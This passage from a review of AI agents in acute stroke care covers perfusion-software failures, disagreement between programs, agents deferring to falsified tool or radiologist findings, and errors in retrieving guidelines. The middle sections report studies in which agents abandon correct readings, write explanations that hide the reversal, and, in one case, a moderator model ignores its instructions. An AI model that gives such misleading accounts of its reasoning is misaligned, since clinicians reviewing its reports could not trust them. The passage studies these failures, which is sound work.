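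A scan can also stop too early. Contrast reaches the tissue beyond a clot late and leaves it slowly, so a short scan may end before the contrast curve has come back down. Blood volume is calculated from the area under that curve, so losing the end of the curve makes the estimate too low. Programs that define the core by blood volume may then count living tissue as dead. *Effect of Extended CT Perfusion Acquisition Time* (Borst, Marquering and colleagues, 2015) investigated this in 36 patients because scans shorter than 60 seconds were common, even though some researchers considered them too short. Such scans still occur, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, who scanned for 45 seconds although they report that RAPID's specifications call for 60 to 70.

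A weak heart delivers the contrast late and spread out, so a short scan is more likely to end too soon. *Utility of automated CT perfusion software in acute ischemic stroke* describes the resulting arterial curve as low, slow to rise and broad, and reports similar problems with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that is a common cause of stroke. According to *Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke*, the software may overestimate the core because the contrast passes slowly, and patients with heart failure may need a stricter flow cutoff. The invented patient's 85 mL could easily arise this way.

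The choice of artery matters because the software compares every voxel with that artery's curve. In one scan from Kim and colleagues, the first point chosen gave an almost flat curve, and moving it by one voxel in one direction and two in another gave a normal one. Small arteries share their voxels with the tissue around them, which makes the arterial curve too low and the calculated flow too high. This error largely cancels out when the two sides of the brain are compared, but not when a program uses a fixed cutoff. A wrong arrival time is harder to correct. If the software picks a vein, its reference curve starts several seconds late, every Tmax comes out too short, and tissue with too little blood flow can look normal. Automatic programs now avoid most such problems, according to *Pictorial Review on Imaging Findings in Cerebral CTP*, but sometimes a person still has to correct the analysis.

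A narrowed carotid artery in the neck can have the opposite effect. Contrast reaches one side of the brain late, so tissue that gets enough blood can still exceed the 6-second cutoff. This enlarges the reported mismatch and makes the patient look like a better candidate for thrombectomy than she is.

Tissue that died in an earlier stroke has very little flow, so a simple flow cutoff would count it as part of the new stroke's core. To guard against this, Olea's software counts low-flow tissue as core only if its contrast is also more than 2 seconds late, and MIStar ignores any core outside the area of delayed flow (Suomalainen, Martinez-Majander and colleagues, 2022, *Comparative analysis of core and perfusion lesion volumes*). An old infarct next to the new one could still be counted as core.

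Even a technically perfect scan can mislead if it is done at the wrong time. Soon after a stroke begins, blood flow may fall below 30 percent of normal in tissue that is still alive and will survive if doctors open the artery quickly. Radiologists call this a "ghost core". Later, the clot may break up by itself, and blood may return to tissue that has already died, so the scan no longer shows that tissue as core. The software can also miss infarcts in some locations. Buoso and colleagues show two patients with infarcts confirmed by MRI, one deep in the brain and one in the cerebellum, for whom RAPID reported 0 mL of core and 0 mL of tissue short of blood.

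### How often the analysis fails

In two studies, about one perfusion scan in nine failed. *Comparison of time consumption and success rate* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15 of 135 scans failed at a hospital in Nanjing, 12 of them because of severe movement. CT angiograms failed in only 3 of 302 patients. *Computed Tomography Perfusion Data for Acute Ischemic Stroke Evaluation Using Rapid Software* reports that RAPID's processing failed in 20 of 176 patients. Movement was again the main cause, though the paper lists causes for only 15 of the 20 failures.

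The rate was lower in Helsinki, where Suomalainen and colleagues found that 51 of 1,657 patients (3 percent) had no RAPID maps because of movement or poor contrast. Part of the difference is probably in how the studies defined failure. The Helsinki researchers counted missing maps. In Nanjing, two radiologists looked at the curves and counted every scan on which these were chaotic or incomplete, including any for which software might still have returned a volume. An agent would notice a missing map much more easily than a volume calculated from bad curves.

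The Helsinki patients also had milder strokes, with a median NIHSS of 5 compared with 13 in Nanjing, and patients with severe strokes have more trouble lying still. In Nanjing, the median score was 17 among patients whose scans failed and 13 among the others. Perfusion results are therefore least reliable in the patients most likely to need thrombectomy. The invented patient's score is 16, so her risk of a failed scan is probably above average.

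Chu and colleagues say doctors usually don't repeat a failed scan, because they would have to wait for the first dose of contrast to clear from the brain. Sending the same images to another program rarely helps. Of the 51 Helsinki patients without RAPID maps, only one had clean maps from MIStar and Olea, although the hospital didn't have Olea's software for the whole period.

Perfusion programs warn about some poor scans. Kim and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that is developing its own perfusion software, tested RAPID's warnings. They started with 81 scans that either RAPID or their own program had flagged, and a radiologist judged 60 of these to be unsuitable or usable only with caution. RAPID had flagged 37 of the 60, so the other 23 would have reached an agent as normal RAPID results. The new program had flagged 48. The sample contains no scans that both programs accepted,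 so the true share of poor scans that get no warning could be higher. The researchers also scored the programs only on the 60 poor scans, so false alarms on the 21 acceptable ones didn't count against either program.

### Different software, different volumes

Two programs can process the same scan without failing and still return different volumes. Thormann, Faltass and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core*, using 65 patients with an M1 or M2 occlusion whose arteries doctors had reopened almost completely. In such patients, the final infarct should be close in size to the core at the time of the scan, although it may have grown a little before the procedure. The median final infarct was 7.3 mL.

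Cercare's software gave a median core of 6.5 mL. Siemens's syngo.via gave 40.7 mL with its default setting, which uses blood volume, 18.1 mL with an added smoothing filter, and 24.3 mL with the 30 percent flow cutoff. Changing only the settings could therefore more than double syngo.via's median core. The default, which an agent would get if it left the settings alone, was the least accurate of the three. Cercare's close match to the final infarct partly reflects overestimates and underestimates that balanced out. It did poorly on the largest strokes, with a largest core of 94 mL compared with a largest final infarct of 273 mL.

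Suomalainen and colleagues provide the best figures on how often the choice of CT software changes a patient's classification. They compared three programs with RAPID on the same scans, using the DEFUSE-3 limits.

| Program | Patients | Limits met only with RAPID | Limits met only with the other program | Classified differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIStar | 1,222 | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Syngo.via | 349 | 4% | 17% | 21% |
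| Olea | 596 | 1% | 23% | 24% |

The table uses RAPID only as the standard of comparison, so it doesn't show which program was right. Some of the extra mismatches were false, because 22 percent of the patients who met the limits only with Olea's software, and 15 percent of those who met them only with syngo.via, had not had a stroke. Many patients in this group had mild symptoms and no large clot, so the classification would not have determined whether they had a thrombectomy. Among real thrombectomy candidates, the share could be higher or lower.

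A comparison using MRI comes closer to that group. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation*, applied the DEFUSE-3 limits to 163 Korean patients with a large occlusion at the front of the brain and an NIHSS of at least 6. RAPID and a program from the Korean company JLK disagreed on whether 19 of them, or 12 percent, were eligible. Fifteen qualified only with JLK's program, usually because RAPID had measured a core above 70 mL. Some of the researchers work for JLK and describe the agreement as high, which is fair for the volumes, but the choice of program still determined eligibility under the trial's limits for those 19 patients.

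Unlike CT software, MRI software measures the core from diffusion images, which show where water has stopped moving freely because cells are swelling. It needs the contrast curves only to find the tissue short of blood. Teichmann, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Siemens Healthineers' StrokeSegApp for automated diffusion and perfusion lesion segmentation*, compared one such program with radiologists on scans from a Berlin hospital. On average, StrokeSegApp's core volumes differed from the radiologists' by 0.5 mL, but individual errors were much larger. In one patient, it outlined 2 mL of a 32 mL infarct.

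The DEFUSE-3 limits were the more practical test. Of the 28 patients who met them according to a radiologist's outlines, StrokeSegApp found 23, and it wrongly accepted one of the 28 who didn't. In all five patients it missed, the penumbra it calculated was too small. The researchers checked the images and found that StrokeSegApp had marked the right areas but drawn the borders differently. A doctor viewing those images would probably have seen a good candidate, but an agent with only the volumes would have reported that the patient didn't qualify.

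These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The radiologist drew the perfusion outlines on Tmax maps that StrokeSegApp had calculated, so an error in a map would have affected both the radiologist's outline and the program's. The program also failed on eight perfusion scans because it couldn't find a suitable artery. The scans date from 2008 to 2013, and some of the researchers work for Siemens.

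Zahran and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't treat the outputs of competing perfusion programs as interchangeable. Doing so is a particular risk when patients transfer between hospitals. If the first hospital used syngo.via and the second uses RAPID, an agent comparing the two core volumes could report that the infarct had grown or shrunk when only the software had changed.

### The evidence behind the numbers

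Besides the two volumes, a perfusion program's report typically includes colored maps, the arterial and venous curves, graphs of head movement and any warnings. Most technical failures are visible somewhere in this material, and a radiologist can often spot them in seconds.

| Failure | Visible trace |
|---|---|
| Movement | Spikes in the movement graphs, patches that cross the borders between arteries' territories |
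| Scan cut short | Curves that are still high at the last image |
| Weak heart output | A low, broad, late arterial curve |
| Vein chosen as the artery | Arterial and venous curves that peak together |
| Narrowed neck artery | A wide area of mild delay, and the narrowing itself if the angiogram includes the neck |
| Old infarct | A dark, well-defined area on the plain CT, but normal curves |
| Very early scan | None in the perfusion output |

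An agent that receives only "core 85 mL, short of blood 110 mL" has none of these traces, and it may not receive warnings either. Buoso and colleagues describe an 85-year-old woman with a core of 21 mL, 82 mL short of blood and a ratio of 3.9. RAPID displayed a yellow warning about data quality and contrast timing, which they say called for a careful review of the curves. If the connecting software extracted only the three numbers, she would look like an excellent candidate, with no sign that the curves needed review.

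Much of this evidence would fit in the structured record that a tool returns. Kim and colleagues already give numerical rules for a valid arterial curve: a single sharp peak above 80 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), a quick return to baseline, and a venous peak 3 to 12 seconds later. *Detecting CTP truncation artifacts in acute stroke imaging* uses the same arterial and venous curves to identify scans that ended too soon. The record could include these values, along with the largest head movement, the cutoffs used and the full text of any warning. This information wouldn't reveal a ghost core or an old infarct. To identify those, someone has to know when the stroke began or look at the plain CT.

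A program can also return no volumes when a scan is bad. StrokeSegApp does this when the patient has moved too much, the contrast signal is too faint or the arterial curve is too weak. But users can change these limits, and Teichmann and colleagues raised the one for movement from 15 to 50 mm so that the program would process two patients' scans. As researchers, they knew what they were overriding. An agent with access to the same setting might raise the limit just because the program had returned an error, and the resulting volumes would look like any others.

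## What the agent does when a tool returns a wrong result

Suppose the perfusion software reports a core of 85 mL for the hypothetical patient, whose true core is 20 mL. The agent can pass the number on, ask a doctor to look at the maps, or ignore it and rely on the plain CT. Researchers don't seem to have tested how agents make this choice with stroke software. Most of the evidence comes from agents that answer questions about chest X-rays, microscope slides and other medical images. The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to stroke, though agents probably make similar kinds of mistakes there.

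### Crashes, impossible values and believable ones

A tool can crash, return an impossible value, or return a believable but wrong value. For the ASPECTS calculator, examples would be an error message, a score of 14, and a score of 4 for a scan that should score 8.

Crashes are the easiest tool failures to notice, and an agent can sometimes work around them. In *MEISSA*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read medical images and call tools, and made it small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The agent answered correctly in 10 of 14 chest X-ray cases where a tool failed but recovery was possible. In one of these, one tool crashed and another only repeated the words "the patient". The agent used a third tool's draft report and its own view of the X-ray to locate a broken rib.

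Agents often don't recover, though. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built six kinds of tool failure into tasks where agents look up patients' information and update their records. Depending on the model, 32.2 to 67.8 percent of runs failed on tasks that the same model had solved with working tools. Added software checked what the agent had read and, when it was unclear whether a change to a record had gone through, worked out whether it had. This raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. A stroke agent that got no reply after ordering alteplase would need a check like this, because repeating the order could duplicate the dose.

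Ordinary software can reject an impossible value, such as an ASPECTS of 14, before the language model reads it. A possible value that contradicts other information is harder to catch. Xu and Pedersen (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, studied this problem in retail customer service. They measured how improbable each tool reply was under the model and how much it changed the model's next action. Incomplete replies stood out clearly, but only some inconsistent ones did. Some faulty replies that were not unusual under the model still shifted it toward actions that would change a customer's records.

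A believable false value is the hardest case because nothing in the tool's reply looks unusual. *RSure-Agent* (2026) reports on agents that analyze satellite and aerial images. Their tools' error rates ranged from 22.7 to 41.3 percent across three benchmarks, and the tools reported none of these errors. When a task included a wrong tool result, the error carried through at least 82 percent of the time.

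*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes a similar test on 344 medical images. Researchers injected faults and measured the share of answers that were wrong but self-consistent. That share rose from 6 to 29 percent for models that answered in one step. For agents that used tools, it rose from 5 percent to 38 or 44 percent, depending on how they retrieved the image. Asking such an agent again would probably produce the same wrong answer.

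To catch a believable error, an agent needs information from outside the tool's reply. It could use its own reading of the image, a result from another tool, or knowledge of how often the tool is wrong.

### Giving up a correct answer

Psychologists call it a commission error when a person abandons a correct judgment because an automated aid contradicts it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested whether agents make this error. In August 2026, they ran four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a public set of radiology images.

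The agent first answered from the image alone, with a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. The researchers kept that answer fixed and introduced a false finding, made by reversing the correct one. In one version of the test, the agent could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the false finding as structured data. In another, the agent received the same finding in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The agent then answered again, without having been told that a finding might be false.

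The main measure counts only questions the model had answered correctly without a tool, so in every error the model gave up a correct answer. The table lists the models from lowest to highest tier in Anthropic's ordering.

| Model | Accuracy without a tool | Gave up after false tool result | Same, but told to verify | Gave up after false radiologist statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 9 of 18 (50.0%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
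| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 3 of 14 (21.4%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

The higher-tier models resisted the false tool result much better, but apparently not because they read the images better. Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate on its own, yet it gave up the most correct answers. When the false result denied a finding that was present, which in stroke could mean hiding a clot, three of the models gave up correct answers more often and Sonnet 5 did so slightly less often. The rates in these cases ranged from 16.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to 87.5 percent for Haiku 4.5.

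The radiologist's statement had a strong effect on all four models. Opus 5 gave up 10 of 13 correct answers after the radiologist's statement and 1 of 13 after the tool result. No model gave up a correct answer after the tool result if it had kept that answer after the radiologist's statement. Roy and colleagues had expected no difference between the two sources, because an earlier experiment with clinicians found that wrong advice did the same harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

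The test can't establish that agents defer to human authority, because the two findings also reached the agent in different ways. The tool result arrived as data after the agent had asked for it, whereas the radiologist's statement was ordinary text in the user's message. The agent may instead have been deferring to the user, or discounting anything in a tool's format. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the tool's finding in the user's message and deliver the radiologist's finding through a tool. The second combination matters for stroke because an agent that searches a patient's record would receive another hospital's radiology report through a tool.

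The apparent resistance was also partly an artifact, because Roy and colleagues counted an agent's unchanged answer as resistance even if the agent never called the tool and so never received the false finding. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases and changed its answer in 3 of those 8, a rate of 37.5 percent rather than the 20 percent calculated over all 15. Excluding cases without a tool call barely changed the other models' rates.

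The study is a small pilot, and the direction of its results is more believable than any single percentage. Roy and colleagues had planned to run 251 questions but had only 13 to 18 usable ones per model, so the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. All four models come from one company, and they ran with different reasoning settings. The synthetic tool always contradicted the correct answer outright. Real ASPECTS software is more often wrong by a point or two, and an agent might accept an error that small more readily, or the error might not change its answer at all.

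The rate was lower in a larger test of general image-reading agents. *ToolGate* (2026) reports 309 calls in which the agent had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong output. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of them, or 13.9 percent. The tools made these errors on their own, and many may have had little bearing on the question. Another model classified which outputs were wrong, so the count is approximate.

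### Explanations that hid the change

In the tests by Roy and colleagues, the agent's explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, so a reviewer could not rely on them to find these reversals. The researchers grouped the wrong revisions by model and type of test. In ten of the eleven groups, no explanation noted any disagreement with the false finding. In the remaining group, 2 of 13 did.

The explanations usually cited the image instead. Opus 5 at first described both halves of a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After the radiologist's false statement, it said the same image showed overinflated lungs and "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". It mentioned that this agreed with the radiologist, but not that it had just reported the opposite. When Haiku 4.5 accepted the false tool result, 40 percent of its explanations didn't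 mention the tool.

Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, assigned the labels, and no person checked them. But the diaphragm example doesn't depend on those labels, and it shows why the final explanation is poor evidence of how the agent reached its answer. A doctor reviewing a stroke report would also struggle to tell how the agent reached its answer if it first saw a blocked artery, received "no occlusion" from a detector, and then described the vessels as open. The trajectory would help only if it included the agent's first reading, so the software should store that reading before any tool result arrives.

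Telling the agent to check automated findings against the image reduced errors in three models, as the table shows. With so few questions, none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The explanations were no more candid. All of them now cited the image, but they still never mentioned a conflict.

*ToolGate* also found that instructing an agent to be skeptical helps only partly. When a tool falsely reported that a visible object was absent, an ordinary agent's belief score for the object fell from 0.99 to 0.14, while the score of an agent told to be skeptical fell to 0.46. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but a stroke service shouldn't rely on it.

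### Tools that always find something

Some tools produce believable errors because they can't easily return "nothing found". In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had to say whether a microscope image of fungus contained tissue from the digestive tract, which it didn't. The agent used BiomedParse, a program that outlines whatever structure the user names, to outline "gastrointestinal tissue". BiomedParse outlined 121,312 pixels, and the agent called the area significant and answered yes. In a similar case, the program outlined 5,192 pixels and the agent reported free air in an image that had none.

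Chen and colleagues present this as a false result overriding a correct visual judgment. The published run doesn't include an earlier correct answer, so it is less clear than in Roy and colleagues' test that the agent had a correct judgment to abandon. Either way, the agent treated the outline as proof that the tissue was there.

The same thing happened with a tool that takes a phrase and marks the matching area on a chest X-ray. The patient had a large tumor in the left side of the chest. Another tool correctly reported no tension pneumothorax (a dangerous buildup of air around the lung). The agent then gave the marking tool the phrase "tension pneumothorax", and the tool marked an area, as it does for almost any phrase. The agent accepted this result over the other tool's and reported a tension pneumothorax.

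A tool description could warn the agent about this behavior. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) publishes the instructions for a medical agent, which state that BiomedParse almost never returns an empty outline and that an outline shows only that the program marked something. A stroke agent would need the same warning about any program that outlines "the infarct" on request without first checking whether there is one.

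Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of misleading evidence more directly, by replacing the images that their agent's tools returned. On questions where the agent used image tools, random images lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on average and blank images by 6.8. Switching the tools off lowered it by only 2.8, so the agent did better with no tools than with either kind of replacement image.

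### Teaching an agent which result to use

Giving a model more tools can lower its accuracy even when nobody has tampered with them. *MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to fifteen tools for questions about medical images. The accuracy of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, fell from 54.66 to 38.88 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 67.15 to 64.08 percent when it was just given access to tools. In the failed cases, the researchers found calls at the wrong moment, wrong tools, malformed requests and faulty reasoning about the results, so only part of the loss came from accepting wrong results.

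Lu and colleagues then trained the small model, first to imitate successful runs by GPT-5 and then to practice with live tools. During practice, it received a reward for each correct answer and an extra reward if it had also used a tool. Accuracy rose to 63.09 percent, well above the same model without tools. Much of the improvement came from one set of questions, where accuracy rose from 43 to 81 percent. On the set that Roy and colleagues used, the trained agent scored 70.75 percent, slightly below the 72.91 percent of the original model without tools. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that noisy tool outputs can still lead the trained agent to wrong conclusions.

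*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of two tools that disagree. The agent sent each chest X-ray question to two medical image models. When their answers conflicted during training, the agent accepted one or the other and was rewarded if its final answer was correct. Over many questions, it could learn which model was more reliable for each kind of question.

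On 618 multiple-choice questions, the trained agent scored 73.8 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the better tool alone and 69.3 percent for an untrained agent with both tools. When the tools disagreed and one was right, the trained agent chose the correct answer 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for the best alternative method and 54.0 percent for the untrained agent. Picking a tool at random would give 50 percent. In one published case, the untrained agent chose the wrong answer, probably because that answer came with a longer explanation.

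The improvement is real but modest. On the largest of the three groups of questions, the trained agent was right in only 56.3 percent of conflicts. The training and test questions also came from the same collection. What the agent learns about a tool applies to one version of that tool on similar patients, so a hospital that updated its perfusion software would have to test the agent again and perhaps retrain it.

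TUNE, a system by Huang and colleagues, lets the agent keep its original answer. The agent first answers from the image alone. It then chooses what a segmentation tool should outline and how to display the outline, and answers again. If the answers differ, a final step called the critic compares them and picks one. A single trained model carries out all these steps.

TUNE scored 9.1 points higher on average than a simpler agent that always accepted the answer it gave after seeing the outline. That comparison overstates the benefit of managing the evidence, because TUNE's model had also been trained further. When Huang and colleagues used the same trained model for both methods, TUNE scored 85.9 percent on four data sets and the simpler method scored 79.8 percent, a difference of 6.1 points.

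The most relevant test for wrong tool results used random wrong outlines on 2,494 questions:

| Method | Accuracy with the tool's own outlines | Accuracy with wrong outlines |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Always accept the answer given with the outline | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| TUNE without the critic | 74.5% | 63.5% |
| Full TUNE | 76.5% | 68.6% |

With the critic, wrong outlines no longer did overall harm. Choosing a better way to display the outlines didn't help by itself, and may have made the wrong evidence slightly more persuasive. The critic needed training. When Huang and colleagues gave it only instructions and one example, accuracy fell on all four data sets they tried.

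Accurate outlines can mislead an agent too. On chest X-rays, outlines drawn from expert annotations corrected the model's answer on 8.1 percent of questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 5.7 percent. Some of these changes were due to chance, since the model also went from right to wrong on 3.3 percent of questions in a comparison without any tool. Still, an agent can receive a correct perfusion map and draw the wrong conclusion from it, so testing the perfusion program alone isn't enough.

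### Ignoring a correct tool

An agent that never changed its answer in response to a tool would make no commission errors and would score perfectly on Roy and colleagues' main measure, which includes only cases where the tool is wrong. But it would be useless for combining specialized programs, because it would also disregard their correct results.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an occlusion detector is right in 90 percent of cases and the agent's own reading in 70 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they would disagree 34 times, with the detector right in 27 of those and the agent in 7. An agent that always deferred to the detector would be right in 90 cases, compared with 70 if it always relied on its own reading. Using a tool that is better than the agent therefore means accepting some commission errors, and the agent should aim to defer when the tool is more likely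 to be right.

Opus 5 may rely on the tool too little. Roy and colleagues also ran a version in which the tool returned the true finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the finding was true or false, whereas Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20. Opus 5 therefore probably resisted some false findings because it mostly ignored the tool. It had answered 5 of the 18 questions incorrectly on its own, and the tool was unlikely to help it correct those answers if it ignored true findings too.

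Chen and colleagues describe a more obvious case. Their agent made six tool calls about the chest X-ray of an 18-year-old, and none found anything abnormal. The agent then described a thickened, irregular airway that wasn't there and chose the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the long record of calls made it harder for the model to keep track of the results. When asked why the same X-ray looked normal, the agent kept searching for an abnormality until the software stopped it after 25 rounds.

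An agent can also ignore other agents. In a different test by Chen and colleagues, three simulated specialists considered whether patients in their eighties face high risk from carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery. All three correctly answered no. The model acting as moderator had instructions to follow the majority, but it answered yes.

One remedy is to call tools only when they are likely to help. Chen and colleagues' agent scored 45.9 percent on a set of chest X-ray questions when it had to use tools every time, 54.2 percent when it could never use them, and 62.8 percent when it could choose. This remedy is less useful in stroke, where the agent can't produce a core volume without the perfusion program.

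In a stroke workup, ignoring a correct result could be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. If the detector correctly reported the invented patient's left M1 occlusion and the agent dismissed it as a false alarm, the team might not prepare for thrombectomy. An evaluation should therefore give the agent both correct and wrong results and count both kinds of mistake.

### An agent that never sees the scan

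Roy and colleagues' agents could look at the image and had already answered from it. A stroke agent that works only from text can't see the scan, so if the ASPECTS calculator returns 4, the agent has no earlier reading of 8 to defend. Strictly speaking, it can't make a commission error about the scan, because it never had a correct judgment to give up. It also couldn't follow an instruction to verify the score against the image, although it might still write that it had.

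Huang and colleagues tested how much the image helps the critic settle a disagreement. They gave it 27 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, about images of bowel polyps. The critic picked the right answer in 15 pairs when it had only the text of the answers, barely better than chance. It picked 17 with the original image and 20 with both the image and the tool's outline. The sample is tiny, but the result is expected because the wording of an answer contains little evidence about whether the answer is true.

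A text-only agent can still compare results from different tools. An ASPECTS of 4 means damage in six of the ten regions, which fits poorly with a core of 20 mL. The agent could notice the mismatch, but it couldn't tell from the two numbers alone which one is wrong. The ASPECTS calculator may have misread the scan, or head movement may have caused the perfusion software to miss part of the core. The untrained agent tested by Huai and colleagues did little better than chance at choosing between conflicting tools, even though it could see the X-ray. For a stroke agent, reporting both numbers and asking a doctor to look at the scans would be safer than picking one and continuing.

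Sending the images to the language model would let it interpret them independently, but this would help only if the model can read them well. In MedFlowBench, GPT-5.5 rarely located the lung tumor it was describing. If a model reads head CTs that poorly, its disagreement with the ASPECTS software would be very weak evidence of an error, and letting it overrule the software could do more harm than good. Before using a model as a check, a hospital would have to measure how well it reads the hospital's own stroke scans without seeing any tool results.

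## From findings to a guideline recommendation

In step 4 of the five-step example, the agent applies a guideline to the invented patient's scores, scan findings and volumes. A guideline recommendation has the form "if the patient meets these conditions, give this treatment", so the agent needs the right rule and the right values, and it has to check the values against the rule correctly.

A language model may have learned a guideline during training, but possibly from an old edition. Many developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model passages from a document collection to base its answer on.

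### Errors at each stage

Software usually cuts the guideline into short passages in advance. The agent writes a query, and a search program returns the passages closest to it in wording or meaning. The agent then matches the patient's values to the conditions in those passages and looks for exceptions. For the invented patient, the errors might look like this:

| Stage | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
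| Forming the query | The agent asks about thrombectomy for a left M1 occlusion and leaves out the nine hours | The search returns the rule for the first six hours |
| Retrieving passages | The search returns the 2019 edition | The agent treats perfusion criteria as compulsory |
| Matching values to conditions | The agent uses her disability today instead of her disability before the stroke | She appears too disabled to qualify |
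| Resolving exceptions | She takes apixaban, and the agent misses the caution about recent anticoagulants | The agent overlooks a serious risk of bleeding when it considers thrombolysis |

A search program can easily confuse the thrombectomy recommendations by Prabhakaran and colleagues, because three of them describe nearly the same patient and differ mainly in the time window and the ASPECTS range. Retrieving the wrong one wouldn't change the invented patient's treatment, but it could change treatment for an 85-year-old with an ASPECTS of 4 at nine hours. The recommendation for that score in the first six hours has no age limit, whereas the one for 6 to 24 hours applies only to patients under 80.

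The search may also return a summary instead of the rule. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a ten-point list about the new guideline, mentions that thrombectomy benefits some patients with larger cores. It gives no ASPECTS range, age limit or time window for these patients, so an agent that retrieved only this list would have no conditions to check a patient against.

Matching can fail because of a single word. Prabhakaran and colleagues consider thrombectomy reasonable within six hours for a blockage of the "dominant" M2 branch, the one that supplies at least half of the middle cerebral artery's territory. Neurologists also use "dominant" for the side of the brain that handles language, usually the left, and the guideline includes a note that the word doesn't refer to left or right here. An agent that retrieved the recommendation without the note could read "left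 M2 occlusion" as a dominant one and recommend thrombectomy. The guideline advises against thrombectomy in M2 branches that aren't dominant, so a detector that reports only "left M2 occlusion" doesn't give the agent enough information to decide.

Exceptions often appear some distance from the recommendation they limit. The late-window recommendation for an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 applies to "selected patients", a phrase marked with an asterisk. Its note is on the next page, after five more recommendations. According to the note, the trials included few or no people who were over 80, had kidney failure, had very high blood pressure that resisted treatment, or had less than three months to live. A search that returns one short passage would probably leave the note out.

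The exceptions for thrombolysis are even harder. The guideline uses colors to grade many of the situations in which a doctor might hesitate to give the drug, with bluer shades for relative safety and redder ones for relative harm. Software that converts the document to plain text can lose the colors and therefore the grading.

An agent can also apply a reassuring finding too widely. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a national study of patients who had taken an anticoagulant of the same class as apixaban in the seven days before their stroke. Among patients who received thrombolysis, taking one of these drugs was not associated with more symptomatic brain bleeding. But doctors had selected only about 2,207 of the 22,977 exposed patients for the treatment, and the researchers knew of a dose within the last 48 hours for just 25 of them. If the invented patient had taken apixaban this morning,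 the study would provide almost no evidence that thrombolysis was safe for her.

Even the strength of a recommendation can be unclear. The guideline gives thrombolysis between 4.5 and 9 hours a grade of 2a, but words the recommendation as "may be reasonable". Elsewhere, it typically uses "is reasonable" for grade 2a and "may be" or "might be reasonable" for the weaker grade 2b. An agent should report both the grade and the wording, because reporting only one would hide the discrepancy.

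### A stroke test with written findings

The closest test of this step in stroke is *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), by researchers in Shanghai. In it, language models recommended a treatment from a one-paragraph description of each patient, which could include symptoms, medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and the text of imaging reports. No model processed a scan, so the results show how well the models used written findings and exclude errors from imaging tools an agent would have called.

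The framework has three components, which the researchers call agents. One summarizes the case. Another takes the model through four diagnostic steps that neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians derived from guidelines. The last restricts the answer to thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical treatment or "not an ischemic stroke". They run in a set order, and the rules are part of the instructions, so the framework is more like a fixed pipeline than an agent that plans its own work and searches for guidance.

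The main tests used 1,055 past cases from one hospital, 721 from a second, and 144 published case reports, many of them unusually difficult. Two senior stroke doctors first checked that the treatment each patient had received followed guidelines. The researchers then compared each answer with that treatment. The table shows the share of correct treatment recommendations in the pooled cases.

| Model | Alone | With the framework |
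|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 68.5% | 83.0% |

The reported average improvement of 18.9 percent is relative, and the average gain was about 11 percentage points. About half the patients had received standard medical treatment, so a program that always recommended it would have scored a little over 50 percent. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than that on its own and only slightly better with the framework. DeepSeek-R1's 83 percent is much more useful, but it still means a wrong recommendation for about one patient in six. Newer models may do better.

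The researchers removed or replaced parts of the framework to find out what helped. Following the short series of steps raised treatment accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with asking for an answer directly. A longer series raised it by 5.2 points, so adding more of the guideline to the instructions didn't help further. Restricting the answers to four options added 3.8 points, and summarizing the case added only 0.6. Since a summary can omit important details, this small gain may not justify the risk in an emergency.

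The same design choices had different effects when the models had to identify the cause of the stroke. On that task, summaries raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and restricting the answers lowered it by 5.1. A hospital therefore can't assume a design that works for choosing a treatment will also work for the diagnosis in the same report.

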